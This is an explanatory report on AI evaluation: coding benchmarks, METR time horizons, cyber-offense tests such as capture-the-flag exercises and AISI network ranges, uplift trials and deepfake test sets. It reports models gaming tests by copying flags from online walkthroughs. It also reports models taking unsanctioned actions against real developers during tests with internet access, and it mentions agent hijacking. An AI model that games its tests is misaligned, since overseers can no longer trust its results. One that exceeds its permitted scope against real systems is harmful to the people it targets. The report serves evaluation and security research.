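| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

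In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. On the harder version, the gap between the best and worst models in the table grew from about 11 points to 28, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth.

Readers need the share of solutions that pass the blocking criteria as well as the score, because two different models can get the same score. A model would score 45 percent if half of its solutions passed and those solutions earned 90 percent of the available points on average, or if 90 percent passed and earned half of the points. A score of 45 percent therefore does not mean that a maintainer would accept 45 percent of the model's changes. The first model would be more useful to someone who wants finished work, and the second to someone who is willing to tidy up the code.

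A low score is also weak evidence that a model can't help attackers. Code for breaking into a system only has to work; it doesn't have to follow a project's naming conventions. The maintainer's standard matters more for an attacker who wants to slip a harmful change into an open-source project, because that change has to look like good work.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in March 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

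To calculate it, METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. The model then attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools and lets it work step by step. METR fits a curve to the results. The chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where h is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 8 hours and b is 1. The model has a 50 percent chance on an 8-hour task, an 80 percent chance on a 2-hour task and a 20 percent chance on a 32-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore only 2 hours, and anyone who needs reliable work should look at that figure first.

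METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and that the model usually finishes several times faster. The human times come from people new to the task, and someone who already knew the codebase might need much less time. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. As with pass@k, retrying helps only with the tasks that had mixed results.

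Models improved so quickly that METR ran short of long tasks. The version METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours (95 percent confidence interval: 8.5 to 55 hours), but METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

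In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier plot, whereas Ziegler and colleagues calculated seven months in 2025. If a horizon of 50 minutes in March 2025 doubled every four months, it would reach about 27 hours by November 2026, though this is a projection and not a measurement.

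Progress was less clear on tasks whose answers software can't check. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already found that models' performance drops substantially when people, rather than software, judge the whole result.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real work. Naam calculates that, at 80 percent success, METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data on its internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. Naam inferred those estimates from a separate index of model ability instead of using METR's direct measurements, so the conversion may account for part of the gap. The rest is plausible because work inside a company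 is messier than METR's tasks and depends on unwritten knowledge. The gap matters less for security tasks with a definite end point, such as getting a program to crash, because they are more like METR's tasks than ordinary office work.

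## Measuring the security risk of code generation

Code generation poses two security risks, which need different tests. A model can write a program that does everything its user asked for but still lets a stranger read the user's data, which harms the user and their customers. A model that programs well may also be good at breaking into other people's programs, and could help attackers harm whoever they choose to target.

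### Insecure code written for ordinary users

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a web page where customers can look up their orders. A functional test logs in as a customer and checks that the right orders appear. It doesn't check whether that customer can also see other customers' orders, because the specification didn't cover that.

Testers look for such flaws in two main ways. In static analysis, software reads a program without running it and flags patterns that often cause trouble, such as a password written into the code. This is fast enough to check thousands of programs, but it raises false alarms about code that is safe in context and often misses the absence of safeguards, such as a permission check. In an exploit test, the tester runs the program and tries a specific attack on it. A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw, but a program that withstands one attack may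 still be open to others. Static analysis can therefore overestimate or underestimate the share of flawed programs, while sound exploit tests give a minimum.

Testers need to check each program for both function and security, and the useful figure is the share of all programs that pass both kinds of test. Separate totals don't give this share, because if 60 of 100 programs work and 50 are secure, anywhere from 10 to 50 could be both. A security score alone can also mislead, since a model that refuses every request would score well without producing any working code.

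BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Vero, Mündler and colleagues, combines 28 kinds of server application with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs for 62 percent of the tasks. On average, the researchers successfully attacked about half of each model's working programs.

SusVibes, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues released in December 2025, uses 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. A coding agent using Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 61 percent of them, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5 percent, so about one in six working solutions was secure. The researchers chose only requests where human programmers had originally written vulnerable code. The ratio is therefore probably better on ordinary requests, and it doesn't show that the model was worse than people.

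Both results are for models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models write working code far more often, but that doesn't show how much of their working code is secure.

### From quiz questions to new flaws

Tests of whether a model can help attackers range from quizzes to trials with people.

| Test | What success shows | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model knows facts about security | Whether it can use them |
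| Capture-the-flag exercises | It can solve a security puzzle | Large, messy systems with no guaranteed solution |
| Reproducing known flaws | It can make use of a real flaw | Usually, finding the flaw |
| Finding new flaws | It can discover weaknesses that nobody has reported | Turning them into an attack on a whole organization |
| Simulated networks | It can link many steps into a complete attack | Usually, defenders who respond |
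| Uplift trials | It makes people more capable attackers | Attackers unlike the participants, and newer models |

Knowledge questions take the fewest resources to run. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a 2024 benchmark of hazardous knowledge by Li and colleagues, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores about 62.5 percent.

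In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model attacks a small practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its exercises into four levels of difficulty. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level exercises, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI also converts results on short cyber tasks into time horizons, as METR does for software tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

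The flag makes scoring easy, but a model can sometimes get it without solving the exercise. When CAISI, the US testing center, reviewed runs on Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from past competitions, it identified three cases in which GPT-5 had found a flag or walkthrough online and one in which o3 had. In an example NIST published, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough and submitted the flag from it. A flag obtained this way gets the same score as one obtained by solving the exercise, so testers have to read the record of what the model did.

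Tests with known flaws use real software. For each of 1,507 past vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), CyberGym gives a model a description and asks for an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the same input doesn't crash the repaired version, which is meant to show that the model used the flaw described. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that the instructions don't make this restriction clear. A model that crashes the program through a different flaw, possibly one nobody knew about, gets no credit.

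A crash is also much less useful to an attacker than control of the machine. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. It gives partial credit for 16 stages, the last of which is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code on the target. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and counts only that last stage, but it switches off the software's standard protections. Its developers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws can lead to full control. A raw score of 42 percent on ExploitGym would therefore be about 65 percent of the highest possible score.

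A model's training data may include old flaws and explanations of how they work. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench but 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Contamination may explain part of the 61-point drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, or some may be impossible, so the drop is an upper limit on the effect of contamination.

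Testing models on flaws that nobody has reported avoids this problem but takes more work, because experts have to confirm that each finding is real and new. Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, does this on real software and hardware in its FrontierCyber benchmark. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
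|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and its predecessor did about equally well on the three lower levels. The difficulty labels are evidently a rough guide to how hard the challenges are for models. An evaluator who skipped the hard challenges because a model failed the medium ones could miss much of the model's ability.

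### Simulated networks

An attack on an organization usually takes many steps, and a model that can do each step separately may fail to combine them into a complete attack. AISI therefore builds simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and gives a model a starting point and a goal. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company with about 20 computers. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, and a complete attack on it has seven steps.

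AISI reports the average number of steps a model completes as well as complete attacks, so it can measure progress in models that never finish an attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on the two networks and finds that performance rose steadily each time testers multiplied the computing effort, with no sign of leveling off. A model may therefore fail only because the tester gave it too little computing effort.

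| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Claude Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

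Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the Mythos Preview results come from a later version than the one AISI first tested. The later version was the first model to complete both older networks.

Zero Energy is the hardest network AISI has built, with stronger security controls than The Last Ones. Its designers did not deliberately plant a route through it, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models still found attack paths. This makes the result much stronger evidence than a success on The Last Ones, where a model could benefit because every such puzzle has an answer. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

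Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also notes that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures still show a large difference between the models, but Astra's 12 successes become harder to interpret. All 12 were on one network, so they show that Astra was reliable there but not how many other networks it could get through.

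Some simple arithmetic shows how much the missing defenders could matter. Suppose a model always completes a 32-step attack when nobody is watching, but a real security team would have a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping it at each step. The chance of a complete attack is then

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

or about 19 percent. A careful attacker would take quieter steps, and a good team would notice some steps far more often than others, so the real figure could be well above or below this. AISI's networks impose no penalty for setting off alarms, which means the models have had little reason to be quiet, and their results can't show how well they would do if they tried.

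Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports the newest results, from AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. On a small corporate network called Doing Life, Kimi succeeded in three of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos 5 in two, which is no real difference. Neither model got through Zero Energy. Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos 5, but anyone can download Kimi because Moonshot has published its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

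Evaluators have to keep networks like these apart from real systems. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs with internet access, because a real attacker would have it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, including some by Claude Mythos 5 against the developers of a real software project. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it tightened limits on internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests before resuming most of its work. The internet limits make a test less like a real attack, but they also stop models from looking up answers.

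### Trials with people

All of these tests measure a model working alone or with a tester's tools, whereas an uplift trial measures how much a model helps a person. RAND gave 157 people three complete attack exercises between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Only half of them could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

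Differences in attack completion rates were generally too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest exercise, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical training. Novices gained most on the first questions. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that AI helped novices get started and stay motivated, rather than improving their performance on every task.

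An uncertain result in a trial of this size is only weak evidence that AI has no effect. Suppose 38 percent of 40 novices finish with AI, and 20 percent of another 40 finish without it. The uplift is 18 points, but the 95 percent interval runs from about −1 to 37 points, so the trial would be consistent with both no effect and a very large one. Almost everyone failed the harder exercises with or without AI, so those exercises could show little difference between the groups.

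The models' safeguards also reduced the measured effect. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Aguirre and colleagues therefore measured the help people could get from the products as sold, unlike AISI, which tested the models' capabilities with safeguards off. The trial also ended before Mythos Preview was released. Participants in the trial had to direct the AI themselves, and a model that completes an attack without direction could help a novice far more.

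### CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models

CAISI has used many of these tests to compare Chinese models with American ones. In 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI ran DeepSeek's published weights itself instead of using the company's online service, so the results apply to the models that anyone can download.

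The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where NIST reports that the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable to agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows hidden instructions in text it reads while working, such as an email. Hijacking endangers the people who use the model and has little to do with how much the model would help an attacker, so combining the two findings into one verdict on "security" would be less informative than either finding alone.

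Comparisons like this depend on which benchmarks the tester picks. In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. V4 looked roughly level with the best American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but CAISI found it behind on others from its own set, including a collection of capture-the-flag exercises. Developers and government agencies can both give a false impression with accurate scores, which is a good reason to fix the set before seeing any results.

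CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench flaws taken to full control | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

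The American average of 76 percent comes from Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 could score 32 percent on ExploitBench without ever gaining full control because the benchmark gives partial credit. An analyst needs the second row to judge whether a model can give an attacker control of a machine, and the first row for early warning of progress.

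The agencies called the assessment preliminary. They ran only a few tests, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, but did not need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The table therefore compares the models' abilities, not how much they would help an ordinary user, and ranking them by that help might reverse the order.

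Governments can use the lag between open and closed models to estimate how long they have to prepare. In AISI's analysis of narrow cyber tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 from June 2026 performed about as well as a closed model from February, and by another measure about as well as one from the previous November, a lag of four to seven months. AISI found Kimi K3 far behind the American models, but less than five months later it found Kimi K3's successor level with Claude Mythos 5 on Doing Life.

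### The evidence on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could secure their software. Some skeptics thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and reached one conclusion about the model's skill at finding flaws and another about its skill at exploiting them.

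To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The intervals overlap, so the index alone doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was further ahead. Epoch AI's stronger evidence is that Mythos Preview did much better on the tests that still had room for improvement and could often turn a flaw into full control of a program, which earlier models rarely managed.

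Two features of the tests had hidden the difference. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models were already near the maximum score. Scores of 95 and 96 percent on easy tasks are almost no help in predicting how two models would do on hard ones.

Epoch AI could not identify a public benchmark for finding flaws on which the best models still had room to improve. Instead, it counted the serious flaws that 21 organizations had published. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with a surge in spending on the search for flaws, including up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Companies that search harder with the same tool will probably find more flaws, so the rise alone does not show that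 the tools improved.

Some evidence suggests that earlier models could have found many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. The security company AISLE reported that small open models recognized several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. However, AISLE had given the models the relevant pieces of code, and recognizing a flaw there is easier than finding it in a whole program. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview analyzed it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than the earlier tools. But code that so many people and tools have searched may have few flaws left for even a much better tool to find.

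A fair test would give an old model and a new one the same code and the same budget, then count the flaws that experts confirm and the time the experts spend checking. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in this area is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. Suppose two tools each find 10 real flaws, one among 100 reports and the other among 20. If each report takes four hours to check, the first tool's reports take 400 hours and the second's take 80, so a small team might have time to use only the second.

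Epoch AI seems right to conclude that Mythos Preview's jump in exploiting flaws was real but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. This fits the later results on simulated networks, where a model has to exploit flaws, not just list them. A government that had asked only whether Mythos Preview was "better at hacking" would have missed the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them.

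### Why a capable model does not settle the risk

The skill that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps the owner fix it. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. A high score for finding flaws can therefore mean more security or less, depending on who uses the model first, how quickly they can repair what they find, and whether other people install the repair.

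Safeguards also come between ability and use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 10 times would get through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

The company also watches for suspicious accounts, which may lower the real figure. One answer is also seldom enough for a whole attack. A downloaded model has no such barrier, because its users can remove the safeguards, as CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

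*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by urging organizations to reassess their resilience now. This advice is reasonable even though the test had no defenders, because improving a network takes time and the models are advancing quickly. But organizations can't use the test to estimate how likely an attack is.

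Counts of real flaws and attacks come closer to answering that question. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. That was more than twice the total for 2025. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July the security firm VulnCheck put the share of AI-discovered flaws that attackers exploit at about 1 percent, and that one of its researchers said AI was so far helping research more than attacks.

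If the total number of flaws doubled from 50,000 to 100,000, defenders would have to deal with 1,000 exploited flaws instead of 500, even if the exploited share stayed at 1 percent. They would also have to sort through twice as many unexploited flaws to find them.

The available counts suggest that exploited flaws have increased, but more slowly than recorded ones. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Cisco's security researchers found a 105 percent rise in published flaws in a year and a 37 percent rise in additions to the US government's catalog of exploited flaws. Additions to the catalog therefore fell by about a third relative to published flaws (1.37 / 2.05 ≈ 0.67). Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's researchers counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with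 127 in all of 2025. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about 212, two thirds more than in 2025.

For the same eight months, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that draws on several catalogs, shows 674 flaws newly listed as exploited, almost five times Google's figure. The catalogs list a flaw when somebody reports an attack, even if the flaw is years old. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, partly because more organizations can now register a flaw, which raises the recorded number even if the software has not changed. The same objection applies to comparing Cisco's two growth rates. The comparison is a useful sign that known attacks have not grown faster than discoveries, but it is little help in estimating the chance that attackers will exploit any one flaw.

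The number of known attacks also depends on who is monitoring for them. In November, VulnCheck put vulnerable copies of OpenEMR, a program for medical records, on the internet as bait. Attackers began using five newly registered flaws within 24 hours. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) counts eight OpenEMR flaws that attackers exploited over the following weeks. None of the eight appeared in the US government's catalog, so an agency that relied on it alone would have recorded none of these attacks.

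## Building a test set of deepfakes

Like a catalog of exploited flaws, a collection of deepfakes is limited to those that somebody made for the purpose or noticed in circulation. A detector's score depends largely on the material chosen for the test. A detector that scores almost perfectly on old face swaps may do little better than guessing on this year's videos.

### Choosing the fakes

The main kinds of manipulation leave different parts of a recording untouched.

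| Manipulation | What is synthetic | What may be genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | One person's face on another's head | The body, voice and setting |
| Lip sync | The mouth, moving to new words | The rest of the face and the setting |
| Voice cloning | The speech | The video, if there is one |
| Altered context | The background, an object or a bystander | The main person |
| Full synthesis | The whole recording | Nothing |

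A detector that looks for the edges of a pasted face won't find any in a fully synthetic video, so testers need a separate score for each kind of deepfake. They should also start from the attack they are worried about, because a ministry that expects cloned voices on the telephone learns almost nothing from a test on face swaps.

Most test sets reflect an older worry about faked video of public figures. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, classified 13 widely cited benchmarks and found that 10 covered video of public figures' faces, while the other three covered audio or sound with video. None covered live calls, or the fake intimate images that people make of classmates and acquaintances. Yet in 2024 fraudsters persuaded an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer $25 million by using a live video call on which everyone else was synthetic. Raza wants researchers to move their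 effort toward such harms. A security agency has reason to keep some public-figure video in its test set as well, because a foreign intelligence service might save a convincing fake for a crisis, and counts of past incidents would not reveal that risk.

The choice of generators matters as much. The fakes in two of the most popular sets, FaceForensics++ and Facebook's, come largely from models that predate 2019, according to *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025). *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer set, made with seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. One detector had an AUC of 0.929 on videos that Alibaba's Wan 2.2 made from text and 0.567 on those from Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5, a difference that an average over generators would hide.

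Generators' rules also affect what a test set contains. DF26 shows people speaking in public, but because of platform restrictions, the researchers did not use the four commercial systems to make official statements, such as speeches at a podium. The set therefore lacks commercially generated fakes of such scenes, which someone impersonating a minister would want.

### Genuine items, compression and the people shown

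The genuine items should differ from the fakes only in being genuine. If the genuine videos are sharp and the fakes are heavily compressed, a detector can get a perfect score by measuring compression. Miyachi and Uys (2026) note in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* that shortcuts of this kind distorted results on GenImage, a benchmark with millions of images.

Shykula and colleagues took 271 genuine clips, had a model describe each one, and gave the same description to every generator. They cut all the clips to five seconds, set them to one resolution, and rejected genuine clips with text on screen. This removed many easy clues to which clips were fake, but it also removed the captions and logos that appear in much of what an agency has to check. A test set also needs genuine items that are likely to cause false alarms, which is why Facebook included makeup tutorials and paintings.

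Few recordings reach an analyst in their original form. Social networks shrink and compress them, telephone lines remove part of the sound, and people film screens with their phones. Re-recording can erase fine traces of a generator and add traces of a real camera. The best approach is to keep a clean copy of each item and degrade further copies in the same ways for genuine and fake items. NIST's draft forensic guidelines also call for "dirty" evidence such as low-quality surveillance footage.

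Compressing or shrinking images can make a detector much less effective. Miyachi and Uys report that their company's image detector had an AUC of 0.936 on original images, 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after shrinking. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes a contest in which participants did not know in advance how the images would be degraded. They had 24 hours to process the unlabeled test images, which left little time to adapt a detector to them.

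A test set also needs to balance languages and groups of people. If most of the fakes are in English and most of the genuine recordings are in Hindi, a detector can learn to recognize English rather than fakes. An overall score can also hide poor results for a minority. Suppose 90 percent of genuine recordings are in English, with a false positive rate of 2 percent, and the rest are in a second language, with a rate of 20 percent. The overall rate is only 3.8 percent. *The Competition of Fairness in AI Face Detection* describes a contest that scores detectors on fairness between groups as well as AUC.

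### Making fakes or collecting them

Testers who make their own fakes know the correct label, the generator and the original recording for every item. But they have to guess which tools attackers will use, and the fakes start to go out of date as soon as they are made. Fakes collected from the internet reflect what people actually circulate, including the effects of editing and compression. But someone then has to establish which items are fake, usually without knowing how they were made.

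*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents, using only items that journalists or fact-checkers had verified. Both the fakes and the genuine images differed measurably from those in laboratory sets, where the genuine images include high-resolution portraits. A detector can therefore fail on real-world posts even if it was trained on fakes from the same generator. The best academic or government detector had an AUC of about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos.

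Online collections of deepfakes are skewed toward fakes that someone noticed. Suppose 100 fakes circulate, and people notice 60 of them, mostly crude ones. A detector catches 54 of those 60 but only 10 of the 40 that nobody noticed. A test on the collected fakes would give it a true positive rate of 90 percent, although it catches only 64 percent of all 100.

*Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes a compromise, a set of more than 60,000 fake images and 1,000 fake videos. The researchers imitated the methods of real deepfake makers and simulated sharing on social networks. The labels are certain, but the realism depends on how well the researchers understood those methods. Neither approach gives certain labels together with current, realistic fakes, so a tester should use both and report the scores separately.

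### Leakage, and how to split the data

Leakage happens when the training and test data share something that lets a detector score well without recognizing manipulation. Suppose a woman appears in 50 clips, 45 of them fake. If her clips are split evenly between the training and test data, a detector that recognizes her and always answers "fake" will be right on about 90 percent of her test clips, but this won't help it detect fakes of anyone else.

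In *DEEPFAKE CLI* (2022), researchers divided Facebook's clips at random and got 99 percent accuracy, then found that the same people were on both sides of the split and that the model was learning their faces. *Implicit Identity Leakage* (2022) found that detectors trained only on "real" and "fake" labels still learned to tell people apart, which helped them on clips from the same dataset but misled them on other datasets.

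To prevent this, the tester should divide the people into groups before making any fakes. A face swap involves two people, and both have to be in the same group. With 100 people divided into groups of 60, 20 and 20, the number of possible swaps is

60 × 59 + 20 × 19 + 20 × 19 = 4,300

compared with 9,900 if anyone could be swapped with anyone. The tester loses more than half of the possible fakes, but gets a test that a detector can't pass by remembering faces.

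An original video, every fake made from it and every compressed copy should also stay together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a detector could recognize the room instead of detecting the manipulation. At least one family of generators should appear only in the test set. NIST's forensic program plans to train detectors on older fakes and test them on both older and newer ones, so that examiners can see how much worse the detectors perform on fakes from new generators.

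Test images can leak into a detector's training data before the tester starts, because many detectors build on a model already trained on a huge collection of web images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found benchmark images in such collections, with leakage of up to 10 percent. New, unpublished recordings avoid this problem.

### Facebook's 2020 challenge

Facebook and its partners took many of these precautions in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ran from December 2019 to March 2020. Earlier sets had mostly used videos of public figures without asking them. Facebook paid 3,426 actors, who agreed to let software alter their faces. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team put 486 actors in the training set, 214 in the public test and 260 in the hidden test, and swapped faces only between actors in the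 same set. The team altered about 79 percent of the challenge's own test clips with effects such as blur, overlaid text and dog-face filters. They also added the logos of YouTube deepfake channels to genuine clips only, to mislead detectors that had been trained on YouTube videos against the rules.

The 2,114 participants submitted more than 35,000 models. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the best accuracy was 82.56 percent on the public test and 65.18 percent on the hidden one. The winner on the hidden test had ranked fourth on the public one, so the 17-point gap does not show how much any single model's accuracy fell. Participants could see their public scores and adjust their models, which probably inflated those scores. The hidden test was also harder, because half of its 10,000 clips came from the internet.

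The internet clips mattered because the winning model did much worse on them than on the challenge's own clips. The organizers ranked models by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Lower is better. The winning model scored 0.198 on the challenge's own clips and 0.661 on the internet clips, hardly better than the 0.693 it would have scored by always answering 0.5.

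These figures also put an upper limit on the winning model's accuracy on internet clips. With a threshold of 0.5, every wrong answer adds at least 0.693 to the total log loss, so the model was wrong on at most 0.198 / 0.693, or 29 percent, of the challenge's own clips. If it was right on at least 71 percent of that half and on 65 percent overall, it was right on at most 59 percent of the internet clips. The best AUC on internet clips was 0.734, so some of what the detectors had learned carried over. Much of the winner's trouble may therefore have been poor calibration.

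### Deepfake-Eval-2024

The largest test of this kind on collected fakes appeared five years later. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) drew on TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit whose free tool checked suspicious media. Journalists and fact-checkers could use the tool from April 2024, and the public from September. The researchers added posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated, then removed duplicates and visual items without a realistic face. The final set has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites in 52 languages.

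About 79 percent of the material is in English. If that share holds for the 2,036 videos, the other 48 languages in the videos average about nine videos each, far too few to estimate an error rate for any one of them.

Seven people labeled the items. They looked first for an original source or a fact-check, then for signs of AI such as malformed hands. They excluded items they could not classify, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. When the team's leader rechecked a tenth of the items, the labels differed for 6.6 percent of videos, 7.9 percent of audio files and 9 percent of images. Most differences were over whether to label an item "unknown".

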